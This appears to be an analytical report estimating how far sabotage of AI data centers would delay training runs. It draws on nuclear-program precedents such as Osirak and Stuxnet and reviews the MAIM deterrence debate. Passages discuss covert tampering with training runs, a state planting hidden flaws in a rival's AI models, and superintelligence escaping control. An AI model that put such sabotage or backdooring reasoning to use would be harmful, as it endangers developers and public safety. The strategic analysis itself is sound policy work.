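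The formula assumes that a developer that loses half its computers will also add only half as many as planned in later years. This might happen if the attack frightened investors or if the developer depended on income from the lost machines. But much of the next year's construction may already be under contract. If the developer still added everything it had planned, with *g* at 2.5, it would regain its old level in about 5.3 months and reach the level planned for one year after the attack about 2.4 months late. The 9-month figure is therefore too high for a developer whose expansion continues as planned.

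### Repeated attacks

A second attack could undo the advantage of having a replacement site. In the half-speed example, suppose an attacker disables that site on day 30, when the developer has completed only 11.5 days' worth of the remaining work. If the developer takes another week to move and the run resumes at a quarter of its original speed, it finishes about 133 days late instead of 57.

An attacker could also force repeated restarts. If an attack every 30 days delayed the run by seven days each time, the run would progress on only 23 of every 30 days, or 77% of the time. Meta's engineers had the same problem on a much shorter timescale, when failures every 18 minutes left too little time between restarts.

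But each new attack is harder than the last if the defender responds. The developer can spread the work across more sites, and the government can put air defenses around the remaining ones. The attacker also has to find out where the run has moved. A state might be able to do that, but a small group of saboteurs probably couldn't.

### Tampering that goes unnoticed

Covert tampering can delay a run without destroying anything, because the developer spends time and electricity on work it later has to discard. In the model, *L* is then the time since the last checkpoint the developer still trusts, which may be older than the last one it saved.

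Suppose tampering spoils a run for 30 days before anyone notices, and engineers need five more days to find the cause. If all the machines are still usable, the delay is 35 days, even if the system saved a checkpoint every half hour. If the developer had deleted every checkpoint from before the tampering, it would have to restart the run from the beginning. Regular tests of the model limit the loss by revealing problems sooner.

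Accidental faults can be hard to trace. In silent data corruption, for example, a chip produces a wrong result without reporting an error. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that Meta attributed six interruptions of the Llama 3 run to such faults, and that Google estimated one event every week or two while training its Gemini models. On the 32,000-GPU job, Meta had 37 interruptions from silent corruption or other numerical errors. Engineers traced them to seven servers, and the investigations took from several hours to several days.

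Deliberate tampering might take longer to find than these faults, because a saboteur would try to hide it. But the checks that catch defective chips might also catch tampering, and developers have good reason to keep improving those checks.

Merely slowing a run down would delay it much less. A 5% slowdown that went unnoticed for 54 days would delay the run by less than three days. Accidental slowdowns usually end sooner. *MCCL* cites an average of 72 minutes for those caused by network congestion, though hardware faults can last much longer. *Mycroft* (2025) describes another type of failure, in which training stops without an obvious alert and the machines sit idle until someone notices.

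### Progress in algorithms

Researchers can keep improving their methods while a site is closed. If they find a way to train an equally capable model with less computation, the developer can make up some of the lost time without replacing any chips.

If such improvements cut the computation needed for a given result to a third each year while computing power grows by a factor of 2.5, the developer's effective computing power would grow by a factor of 7.5. Losing half its computers would then delay the developer by about 4 months instead of 9.

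But finding better methods also takes computing power. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used most of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and other research rather than final training runs. A developer that stopped its experiments to finish an interrupted run might complete that run sooner but fall behind on the next one. The 4-month figure is based on research continuing at its usual pace, so it is probably too low for a developer that had lost half its machines.

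After a delay of 163 days, a developer might abandon the original run and train a new model with better methods. The developer might then reach the same capability sooner than by finishing the original run.

### Delay to a run, a developer and a country

Even if an attack delays one training run for a long time, it may delay the developer's overall progress only briefly. A company that trains several models at once might postpone one release and bring another forward. It could also free more machines for training by serving fewer customers, though it would lose revenue it might need for rebuilding.

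How far an attack would set back a country depends on how much computing power its other developers have. The five American companies in Epoch's estimates had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents combined at the end of 2025. Anthropic's largest site accounted for less than 8% of that. Computing power is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, so losing that site would set the combined total back by about one month.

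That calculation assumes the owners of the five fleets share them, which they don't. It is more useful to compare the leading developer with the next one. If the leader loses a year but a competitor in the same country was only two months behind, the country reaches the result at most two months late. To delay the country longer, an attacker would have to disrupt both companies.

A government could also try to move the training run onto computers that frontier labs don't use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* concludes that most AI computing power is probably used outside those labs. However, much of it may be in clusters too small or too scattered for a frontier run.

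A country with one leading developer and no reliable supply of chips is more exposed. Russia, for example, has struggled to replace American processors under sanctions. A national project would also be more exposed if it put its best researchers and most of its chips on a single campus.

### Published estimates

Few published estimates distinguish between the time needed to repair a data center and the delay to a training run. The best-known estimate is in *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report by Gladstone AI. Harris and Harris asked the security lead of an AI data center how long it would take to get back online after a strike on a key component. The answer was "A year? Six months at least."

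TIME relays one person's estimate of a delay of six months to a year for one $2 billion data center. In the model, this is a value of *D*, the time until the site reopens. A developer that could train at half speed elsewhere would finish the 50-day run 57 days late, whether the site reopened after six months or a year. At a tenth of the speed, the delay would be about 163 to 329 days. Only a developer with no other computers would lose the full six months to a year.

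Harris and Harris also warn that a cheap attack could set back an American superintelligence project "by months or even years" because some components are on back-order for several years. Under the model, a delay of months is much more plausible than one of years. The developer would lose two years only if the site stayed closed for more than two years and the computing power available elsewhere gave it less than about 6.5% of its original training speed.

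Their warning is more plausible for the kind of project they have in mind, a government-backed effort that might depend on one secure campus. But they acknowledge that special government powers could considerably shorten the wait for key components. The government could presumably also use such powers to take over other companies' data centers, which would reduce the delay further.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is more cautious. It lists as open questions how effective sabotage would be and how long a country would need to build a data center or reach a given level of AI capability. The answers matter to any state that hopes to deter a rival by threatening its data centers. For now, the most important input to an estimate of the delay is also the least certain, because developers have not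 published how quickly they could move a large training run or how much slower it would be after the move.

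## What sabotage did to earlier weapons programs

States have attacked rivals' nuclear programs since 1942, when the Allies began sabotaging a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway. These cases are the closest precedent for using sabotage to hold back a rival's AI, and historians can compare the delay attackers expected in the older cases with what followed. *Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) studied 16 attacks on nuclear facilities from 1942 to 2007 and found that peacetime attacks delayed the target's program only modestly. Wartime attacks achieved less because they often missed their targets.

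### Israel's strike on the Osirak reactor

A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium, which forms in reactors, or highly enriched uranium, which countries usually make by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. In the 1970s Iraq bought a research reactor called Osirak from France. Iraq had wanted a type that could make enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year, but France would not supply one.

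On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor before it began operating. Amos Yadlin, one of the pilots, recalls in *Israel's Last Chance to Strike Iran* being told at the briefing that the raid would delay Iraq's nuclear program by three to five years.

The actual delay depends on how much plutonium Iraq would otherwise have made. *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (Reiter, 2005) collects estimates that range from 1 kilogram a year (the CIA's) to 8 (Israel's). Iraq's own estimate was 2. Even the most advanced bomb design needs about 5 kilograms. Iraq would have had enough for a bomb after less than eight months of operation by Israel's estimate, but only after five years by the CIA's.

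Iraq would also have had to avoid detection. Making enough plutonium for one bomb would have required moving highly radioactive rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times, with French technicians on site. Reiter concludes that the technicians or international inspectors would probably have noticed, and that France would then have stopped supplying fuel. If he is right, the strike destroyed a reactor that was unlikely to produce a bomb.

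### The argument that the strike backfired

Braut-Hegghammer goes further in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), arguing from new Iraqi sources that the strike triggered a covert weapons program that had not existed before. In the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*, former US State Department official Bennett Ramberg summarizes her finding that Iraq's nuclear work had little organization or consistent political direction before the strike.

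Within months, Saddam Hussein released a leading physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from prison and told him to build a weapon in secret. According to Reiter, the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm the loss of Osirak while it enriched uranium elsewhere. Soviet intelligence taught the Iraqis to disguise and disperse their buildings. By 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge and planned to build 1,000. Jafar expected them to be ready by 1993 or 1994, when Iraq would have enough material for one bomb.

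The claim that Iraq had no weapons program before 1981 may be too strong. Records that American forces captured after 2003 show that Saddam was already telling aides in private meetings that Iraq needed nuclear weapons to confront Israel. His war with Iran could also have led him to spend more on a bomb. There is stronger evidence that the strike made the program better organized and harder to detect than that it gave Saddam the idea.

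### The argument that the strike worked

Yadlin replies that neither Iraq nor Syria, whose reactor Israel bombed in 2007, ever built a nuclear weapon. In INSS's *The Begin Doctrine* (2018), he argues that the strikes delayed both programs for much longer than technical estimates predicted, partly because later events diverted the two governments' attention and money.

Another defender of the strike, Jeremy Tamsett, argues that it forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, which proved too difficult to produce in time. Braut-Hegghammer agrees that the new route was harder and slower. Reiter counters that Iraq would not have had a bomb by 1991 in any case, because its scientists had not solved other design problems.

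Much of the delay Yadlin describes was due to Saddam's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, which nobody could have counted on in 1981. The American-led bombing that followed missed large parts of the hidden program, which inspectors then had to destroy. Without the invasion, Ramberg thinks, Iraq might have had a weapon by the mid-1990s. Still, a delay leaves more time for unexpected events to disrupt a program, which is a benefit even if the attacker can't plan on it.

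Syria is a better example of a strike that worked. North Korea designed the reactor, and Ramberg suggests that Syria lacked the scientific capacity to build another. Civil war later made a new attempt even less likely.

### Stuxnet at Natanz

Stuxnet, malware that most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, report that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. Iran's centrifuges often broke, but this was more than usual, and Albright and his coauthors considered Stuxnet a possible cause.

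In a later study, summarized by the newspaper Dawn, the same team put the number of centrifuges at Natanz at 9,000. If the plant had lost a ninth of its output for a year, Iran would have fallen about 40 days behind. The actual loss could have been larger, since Iran also shut down many other centrifuges, or smaller, since it replaced the broken ones.

Estimates of the delay range from nothing to two years. *The New York Times* reported in 2012 that internal American estimates ranged from 18 months to two years. Ramberg writes of effects lasting months. *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (Barzashka, 2013) calls the evidence of any impact circumstantial and inconclusive.

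The disagreement is partly over what to measure. According to Iran Times, Albright's team concluded that Stuxnet slowed the plant's expansion but did not delay the growth of Iran's uranium stockpile. A Cato Institute article reports that Iran had 839 kilograms of low-enriched uranium in 2008 and 8,271 in 2013. That growth is hard to reconcile with the popular view that Stuxnet crippled the program, though the stockpile might have grown even faster without the malware.

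Barzashka also argues that Stuxnet may have helped Iran, because Iran became more careful about protecting its facilities while other countries wrongly believed the program had suffered a major setback (*Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?*, Infosecurity Magazine). It is plausible that Iran became more careful, but whether it gained from the other countries' mistake is harder to establish, because that depends on what they would have done if they had known better.

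A later attack on Natanz did more physical damage and provoked a clearer response. Iran blamed Israel for an explosion there in April 2021. *Natanz Blast ‘Likely Took 5,000 Centrifuges Offline’* (Lappin, 2021) reports an American policy institute's estimate that the explosion put about 5,000 centrifuges out of service and set the program back by almost two months. Within a week, Iran had begun enriching uranium to 60%, up from 20% and closer to the roughly 90% typically used in weapons.

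### The strikes on Iran since June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 21 June with strikes on nuclear sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. That night President Trump said the strikes had "completely and totally obliterated" the main enrichment facilities.

A preliminary assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency, leaked within days, put the delay at only a few months. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, responded that new intelligence showed Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities. In early July the Pentagon estimated that the strikes had set the program back by one to two years. Rafael Grossi, who heads the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), thought Iran could have some centrifuges running again within months.

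These estimates conflict less than they seem to, because a country might need years to rebuild a large enrichment plant but only months to start a small one, especially if it still had uranium close to weapons grade. The IAEA estimated that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) cautions that this is not a current inventory.

Inspectors have been unable to establish what survived. TRT World's *IAEA* reports that they carried out about a dozen inspections in the months after the 2025 strikes, but none at the three sites the United States had bombed. American and Israeli forces hit nuclear sites again in the war that began in February 2026. An IAEA report of 13 November says inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September but have had no access to other facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog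 urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due the next day, but the bombing began first, and the plant has never been inspected. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access*, reports that its exact location remains unconfirmed.

In October 2026 Grossi said there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. Work at those sites had therefore been interrupted for at least 16 months, much longer than the first leaked estimate. But that estimate was about how quickly Iran could recover, and Iran may have chosen to wait while further strikes were likely. It could also be working at sites that outsiders don't know about. The IAEA says it can't rule out that Iran has diverted nuclear material, which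 is not evidence that it has.

Iran says it will not let inspectors return to the damaged sites until the war ends permanently and the United States meets its conditions. In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council. Dumbacher, of the Council on Foreign Relations, warned after the 2025 strikes that other states might come to see openness about their nuclear work as a risk.

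### Responses that outlast the damage

In several of these cases, the political response lasted longer than the physical damage. The attack on Iraq's reactor took less than two minutes, and Iraq then ran a secret program for a decade. The 2021 explosion set Iran back about two months, but Iran was still producing 60% enriched uranium four years later. The strikes since 2025 can't yet be compared in this way because Iran has not visibly rebuilt the sites.

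Concealment makes each further attack harder to plan. Osirak and Syria's reactor were single sites, as Good Authority points out, while Iran had spread its program across many. Yadlin accepts that Israel's enemies learned from the earlier strikes, and that centrifuges are easier to disperse, hide and protect than reactors.

Except in Syria, lasting restraint took more than a single attack. Inspectors finished dismantling Iraq's program after the country's defeat in 1991. Iran froze parts of its program under an interim agreement with the major powers in November 2013, but cut its stockpile of low-enriched uranium only under the full agreement of 2015. Ramberg concludes that an attacker facing a determined country must be ready to strike repeatedly unless inspectors can do the job. Braut-Hegghammer doubts that repeated strikes are a lasting solution. In the Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks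 on Nuclear Infrastructure*, she argues that strikes delay a program but that the attacker must also address the target's reasons for wanting a weapon.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

A large AI campus resembles Osirak more than a hidden centrifuge plant because it is expensive, fixed and usually visible from above. It is also easier to attack than Osirak in one respect. Israel had to strike the reactor before it started operating, but a burning data center doesn't spread radioactive material, so an attacker could strike it at any stage of a training run.

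Replacing AI hardware is easier than replacing centrifuges. Albright's team estimated that Iran had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges of the type at Natanz, so losing 1,000 used up part of a scarce supply. AI chips are also scarce, but manufacturers sell them commercially, and a developer with money and a spare data hall may be able to resume within months. This advantage disappears if suppliers refuse to sell. France's decision not to rebuild the Osirak reactor helped make the damage there permanent, and sanctions could similarly prevent a country that imports its chips from replacing them.

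Sabotage also has a less lasting effect when the target can copy what it has made. If a strike destroys enriched uranium, the country has to produce more. A developer can copy a trained model to another city within hours, and destroying the original data center after that would not remove the model. An attacker who wants to prevent a particular model must therefore act before the developer copies it. A later strike could still destroy chips the developer would use to train a successor.

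Copying a model would also complicate an agreement after an attack. Inspectors in Iran know roughly how much uranium they are looking for. If a developer secretly copied a model, the original would still be there, so inspectors would have no missing quantity to look for.

The faster pace of AI makes a short delay more valuable. A two-month delay meant little to Iran's decades-old program, but it could decide which of two closely matched AI developers reached a result first. Fast growth also helps the victim recover sooner. Diplomacy is no quicker, however. Iran and the major powers took about 20 months to get from their interim agreement to the full one, and a developer could replace a destroyed site in that time.

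Private ownership has mixed effects on how much sabotage can slow AI development. A threat of attack could slow a private company's construction by scaring off investors, insurers or customers, none of which Iraq's state program needed. But a country may have several AI companies, so an attack on one could leave its domestic competitors untouched. The government might also take over the work and move it to guarded or secret sites. Outsiders would then lose the building permits and company announcements that now help them follow AI development.

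The backlash in Iraq may not be a good guide to how the leading AI countries would respond. Braut-Hegghammer suggests that attacks are most likely to discourage states with little nuclear infrastructure and to spur on those with advanced programs. By that reasoning, the United States or China would rebuild. But Iraq could increase its budget 25-fold because it had been spending so little. American AI companies already spend tens of billions of dollars a year and could not increase that 25-fold, so an attack would probably increase their secrecy more than their effort. A country with a small AI program and no reliable source of chips might give up, as Syria did with its reactor.

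## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the proposal to deter by threat of sabotage

In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that no great power would stand by while a rival built superintelligence, AI that far surpasses humans in nearly every domain. Rivals would threaten to sabotage each other's projects, an arrangement the paper calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

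Under MAIM, the threat of sabotage matters more than the attack, because a government that expects sabotage might decide not to race for dominance. Israel's bombing of Osirak, by contrast, was meant to destroy the reactor. Whether the threat would deter a government depends on several assumptions, and critics have questioned all of them.

### What the paper proposes

The argument is that a state that controlled a superintelligence might use it to overpower its rivals, and a state that lost control of one might endanger everybody. Other states therefore have a reason to stop the project before it succeeds. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published in TIME, describes a scenario in which the United States is the threatened state because China has overtaken American developers and is close to an AI that could improve itself.

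The threatened state would have a ladder of responses, starting with espionage to find out how far the rival had got. The later steps would be covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run, then open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centers and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis explains that starting with mild measures gives the rival several chances to back down and lets the attacker find out whether those measures are enough.

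Delaney (2025) writes in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate, that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang present MAIM both as the default state of affairs and as something governments should maintain. The first claim makes most sense as a statement about what states could do, because nobody has publicly shown that a state sabotaged a frontier training run to hold back a rival. Abecassis asks why states have so far gone no further than export controls.

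The paper recommends ways to stabilize the default version, which could easily go wrong. Governments should tell each other which projects they would attack and how they would escalate. They should learn to distinguish a dangerous project from a data center that only serves consumers, first through espionage and later through inspections. They should build large data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Stargate UAE is badly placed by that standard, because it is near an air base that hosts American troops.

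### Prevention instead of retaliation

The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. Each side kept enough protected weapons to destroy the other even after a surprise attack, so neither could gain by attacking first. Under MAD, a state carries out its threat only after its enemy has struck, whereas under MAIM it would act before its rival had attacked anyone. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, compares this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program.

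MAIM relies mainly on deterrence by denial, which means discouraging an action by making it unlikely to succeed, whereas MAD relies on deterrence by punishment. A government that expected sabotage would have to assume that it could spend billions on a superintelligence and never get one. MAIM becomes deterrence by punishment only at the top of the escalation ladder, where the attacker threatens targets unrelated to AI.

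Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list seven features that made MAD work, including an unmistakable trigger, clear warning of an attack and near-certain retaliation. They conclude that MAIM lacks four of them and may lack the other three. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong standard, because a state that intends to prevent rather than retaliate doesn't need weapons that survive a first strike, and its threat can work even if the victim never learns who carried out the sabotage.

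Anonymity weakens a threat of sabotage less than it weakens a threat to retaliate against saboteurs, because a developer whose chips burn has lost them no matter who set the fire. But sabotage on the lower rungs of the escalation ladder also has to serve as a warning. If engineers mistake it for one of the hundreds of ordinary faults in a training run, they will repair the damage and carry on, and their government will learn nothing about what its rival refuses to tolerate.

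### Would a rival's success be intolerable?

Hendrycks and his coauthors most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design better AI systems without human researchers. They fear it could turn a small lead into a permanent one. Suppose one country is six months ahead and automation makes its research ten times as fast. In the six months its rival needs to reach the same point, the leading country would make as much progress as it would have made in five years at the old pace.

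Wildeford and Delaney doubt that any country will get so far ahead. They estimate that China is about six months behind the United States and that capabilities are advancing at a manageable pace. They note that a country that fell behind could try to steal the leader's model. The lagging country's nuclear weapons might also continue to protect it. Delaney argues that even an ambitious attempt to disable a nuclear arsenal could leave dozens of warheads ready to launch.

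A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, accepted that states would have less reason to attack if they were confident the gap would stay small. The dispute is therefore largely about how suddenly AI will improve. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects many small steps instead of one leap. He also expects uneven progress, with long waits while scientists check discoveries and factories build new products. On that view, no country would face a single moment when it had to attack or submit.

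Governments' beliefs matter as much as who is right. If China's leaders don't expect an American superintelligence to subjugate them, they have no reason to risk a war over it, even if they are mistaken. Mazarr, of RAND, finds that neither the Chinese nor the American government currently seems to expect a moment when one side gains that kind of power, though he thinks that could change if a clear threshold appeared.

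Fear of losing control of an AI gives states a reason to act even when nobody has a large lead. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the risk would alarm a country's allies as well as its enemies. But a government that attacked for this reason would have trouble justifying a similar project of its own. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to sabotage American AI, it would probably also accept limits on its own AI in exchange for an American slowdown.

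### Could a rival see it coming?

Satellites can find a large data center, but they can't show how capable the models inside it are. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Arnold (2025) objects that chips, computing power and buildings are unreliable measures of progress because a better algorithm can matter as much. His example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took far less infrastructure to develop than leading American models and surprised American officials and developers when it was released in January 2025.

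Arnold, a political scientist, also worries that progress could be too fast to follow, that many laboratories could contribute to it, and that the necessary spying would cause alarm. A spy who can tell how advanced a model is may also be able to steal the methods behind it, so the developer's government can't be sure whether the spy meant to monitor progress or steal the methods.

Even good intelligence could produce mostly false alarms if real bids for dominance are rare. Suppose an agency watches 20 large projects, one of which is a real bid. If it recognizes a real bid 90% of the time and mistakes a harmless project for one 10% of the time, it should expect 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones, so about a third of its alarms would be right.

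The agency would also need to know what to look for. Hendrycks has proposed a red line at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. He expects that such an effort would be visible from outside and would take months to produce a superintelligence. Abecassis thinks this red line is dangerously late. Developers already use AI in their research and will automate a little more of it each year, so there may be no step that obviously crosses the line. A model can also become much more capable after its main training, when there is less for an outsider to notice.

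Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response without saying how destructive it would have to be, and rivals seem unwilling to test the limit. Governments could also clarify their limits in talks. This is a fair reply to the demand for an exact threshold, since a vague threat can still deter a state that knows its rivals can see what it is doing. But it doesn't address the problem of detection.

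Inspections would help, and the paper suggests that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand them. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when its threat is justified. The state could avoid this problem by threatening other targets until its rival let inspectors in, but the rival would probably see that as blackmail.

Barnett and Scher, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that a state has to detect and stop a forbidden project within the "breakout time", the time its rival needs to advance secretly from a permitted level of AI to a dangerous one. If detection takes three months and the decision and attack take another month, a breakout time of two months is too short. Governments could lengthen it by dismantling data centers or chip factories, much as earlier treaties reduced fleets and missiles. Abecassis similarly prefers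 to draw the line at making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centers. Both are easier to see than automated research, but limits on them would also delay harmless uses of AI.

### Would sabotage stop the project?

Hendrycks and Khoja consider AI development highly vulnerable to a capable state. The hardware costs billions of dollars and sits in a few very large buildings, most laboratories have weak security, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years.

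Abecassis expects sabotage to slow a project without stopping it. Developers watch a model's performance closely as it trains, so they would probably notice tampering and could return to an earlier checkpoint. An attack on the hardware would have to reach many kinds of machines held by different companies. In war games he has taken part in, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other covertly, and both kept progressing, but more slowly. He had not seen even unrestricted sabotage halt AI development, though he admits the sample is small. The games are also weak evidence because their results depend on what the organizers and players already believe.

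An attacker would have to disrupt several companies to hold back a whole country. Mazarr writes of hundreds of targets and believes that neither the United States nor China could hit them all in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

The attacker may also run out of methods. Barnett and Scher point out that the defender learns from each attack what to fix, so repeated sabotage could become less effective. That would make MAIM least reliable in a long standoff, when its supporters would most need it to work.

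Sabotage could also work by making a government distrust its own AI. Delaney suggests that China might plant hidden flaws in American models, or merely claim to have, and that the United States might then hesitate to use those models for military purposes. A false claim would be easy to make, but it might achieve little once engineers had checked the model and found nothing.

### Would a state carry out the threat?

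A state that attacks its rival's data centers has to expect retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 American Nuclear Posture Review, which said the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same American policy to show that vague threats can deter. But the policy deters sabotage, so the example supports their critics at least as much.

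Before 2026, critics could also object that states treat AI training as a normal activity and missile strikes on civilian data centers as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja expected these norms to change. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, by RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), had called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja replied that the bid for dominance deserves that description, and that sabotage would be self-defense.

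Iran, Russia and Ukraine have since struck data centers, which makes a threat to do so easier to believe. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, conclude from Iran's strikes that data centers become strategic targets as AI becomes an instrument of national power. In their model, a cause-and-effect diagram without numbers, each country tries to expand its supply of chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers while its rival tries to reduce that supply. The model shows that an attacker need not hit the training site and might get further by amplifying local opposition to a new power line.

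The strikes are still poor evidence that a state would start a war to stop an AI project. The attackers were all at war already, and none of them told its enemy to limit AI development or face attack. Ukraine hit data centers in Russia, a nuclear-armed country, without provoking a nuclear response, but Russia had invaded Ukraine more than four years earlier. The strikes better fit Delaney's observation that attacks on American AI would seem less outlandish if China and the United States were already fighting over Taiwan.

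### Would the threatened state hold back?

Rehman and colleagues object that a state might continue its AI program even if the threat is believable and the attack would work, because stopping voluntarily would leave it about as badly off as losing the program to sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even against a state determined to continue. The state would have to divert money from research to protection. It might also avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack, such as fully automated research. If it hardened its sites and refused to negotiate, other states would have clearer evidence of its intentions. This claim is more modest than the original paper's, since a slower, more careful rival may still reach superintelligence.

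The UAE's response to Iran's strikes also suggests that a threatened state would not necessarily restrain its AI development. The country has kept building its AI campus while officials consider how to protect it and spread it out. However, Iran had not offered to spare the campus in return for limits on AI, so the UAE had less to gain from restraint than a state would under MAIM.

Domestic politics could favor either response. Delaney expects American voters to care more about avoiding a nuclear war than about AI dominance, but recognizes that a president might fear looking weak. He gives a 70% chance that China will come to expect near-total loss of power if the United States builds superintelligence alone. If China does, he gives a 60% chance that it will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying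 these estimates gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. The result is sensitive to small changes, since raising each estimate by ten percentage points gives 39% and lowering each by ten gives 15%.

### A test for deciding to attack

A simple calculation helps to show how these disagreements fit together. Let *p* be the chance that the rival's project succeeds if left alone, and *q* the chance that an attack prevents a success that would otherwise have happened. *H* is the harm that success would do to the attacker, and *K* is the cost of attacking, including retaliation. On average, an attack pays when:

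*q* × *p* × *H* > *K*

Suppose *p* is 0.3, *H* is 100 and *K* is 10, with *H* and *K* in whatever units a government uses to compare harms. An attack with a *q* of 0.5 avoids an expected harm of 15, which is more than *K*, so it is worthwhile. An attack with a *q* of 0.2 avoids only 6, so it isn't. The expected harm avoided equals *K* when *q* is one third.

Spreading the project across several sites can push *q* below that level. Suppose an attack has a 70% chance of disabling any one site, each attack succeeds or fails independently, and the project can finish if at least one site survives.

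| Sites the attacker must disable | *q* | Expected harm avoided | Does an attack costing 10 pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 21.0 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.49 | 14.7 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.34 | 10.3 | Barely |
| 4 | 0.24 | 7.2 | No |

If all four sites shared control software or a power supply, one attack might disable them together and bring *q* back to 0.7. Hardening instead lowers the 70% chance of disabling a site, by making the site harder to damage or quicker to restore. If hardening cut that chance to 30%, attacking even a single site would no longer be worthwhile.

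An attack that only causes a delay may also have a low *q*, however much it destroys. Suppose it has an 80% chance of closing the project for six months. The delay prevents the harm only if the attacker can use the time to catch up, negotiate a limit or prepare a defense. If the chance of that is 25%, *q* is 0.8 × 0.25, or 0.2, and the attack isn't worthwhile. The chance of using the time successfully would have to be above about 42% for the attack to be worthwhile.

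The threatened state can do a similar calculation. If it values success at *V* and continuing would cost *C*, it should continue when *p* × (1 − *q*) × *V* is greater than *C*. With *V* at 100 and *C* at 10, it should give up only if *q* is above two thirds. When *q* is between one third and two thirds, the rival gains by attacking and the threatened state still gains by continuing, so the likely result is an attack rather than restraint, which is the danger Rehman and Abecassis describe. Threatening other targets could eliminate this range by raising *C* to 20, but it would probably also bring harsher retaliation and so raise *K*.

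The calculation depends heavily on harms that nobody can measure. If a government values its independence at 1,000 instead of 100, even the attack with a *q* of 0.2 is clearly worthwhile. But if the attack also carries a 2% risk of nuclear war, which the government counts as a harm of 1,000, that risk adds 20 to the expected harm of attacking. With *H* back at 100, even an attack certain to stop the project would then have no net benefit.

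The test also compares attacking only with doing nothing, but a government could wait and learn more. Suppose that in a month it will know whether the rival's project is harmless or has a 60% chance of success, and that it now considers the two equally likely. Attacking today with a *q* of 0.5 has a net value of 5. If *q* falls to 0.4 during the month, waiting is worth 7 on average, because the government attacks only in the dangerous case. If *q* falls to 0.3, waiting is worth only 4, and attacking today is better. A government in that position could attack a project that it would have learned was harmless a month later.

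### Does vulnerability restrain or provoke?

Supporters of MAIM want AI projects to stay vulnerable. Barnett and Scher cite as a Cold War precedent the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited missile defenses that might have undermined nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly advise states to avoid hardening that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. The defender who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's article went further, suggesting that states might agree to keep their computing power concentrated and that one state could threaten to attack another's large underground data center.

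Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that states couldn't fully protect a training site in the near future. They say frontier data centers are too large and produce too much heat to bury easily, and that closing every gap in security and supply chains would take so much time and effort that the developer would fall behind. The argument about heat is persuasive, since a buried campus would still have to release its heat at the surface. But a developer doesn't need full protection to discourage an attack. In the example above, it only has to bring *q* below one third.

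Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. Nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to gain from a first strike, whereas under MAIM both sides constantly prepare one. With Rehman and Mueller, he warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other obsessively for signs of a breakthrough. Arnold describes how this could escalate if a state that feared an attack on its own project attacked its rival's first.

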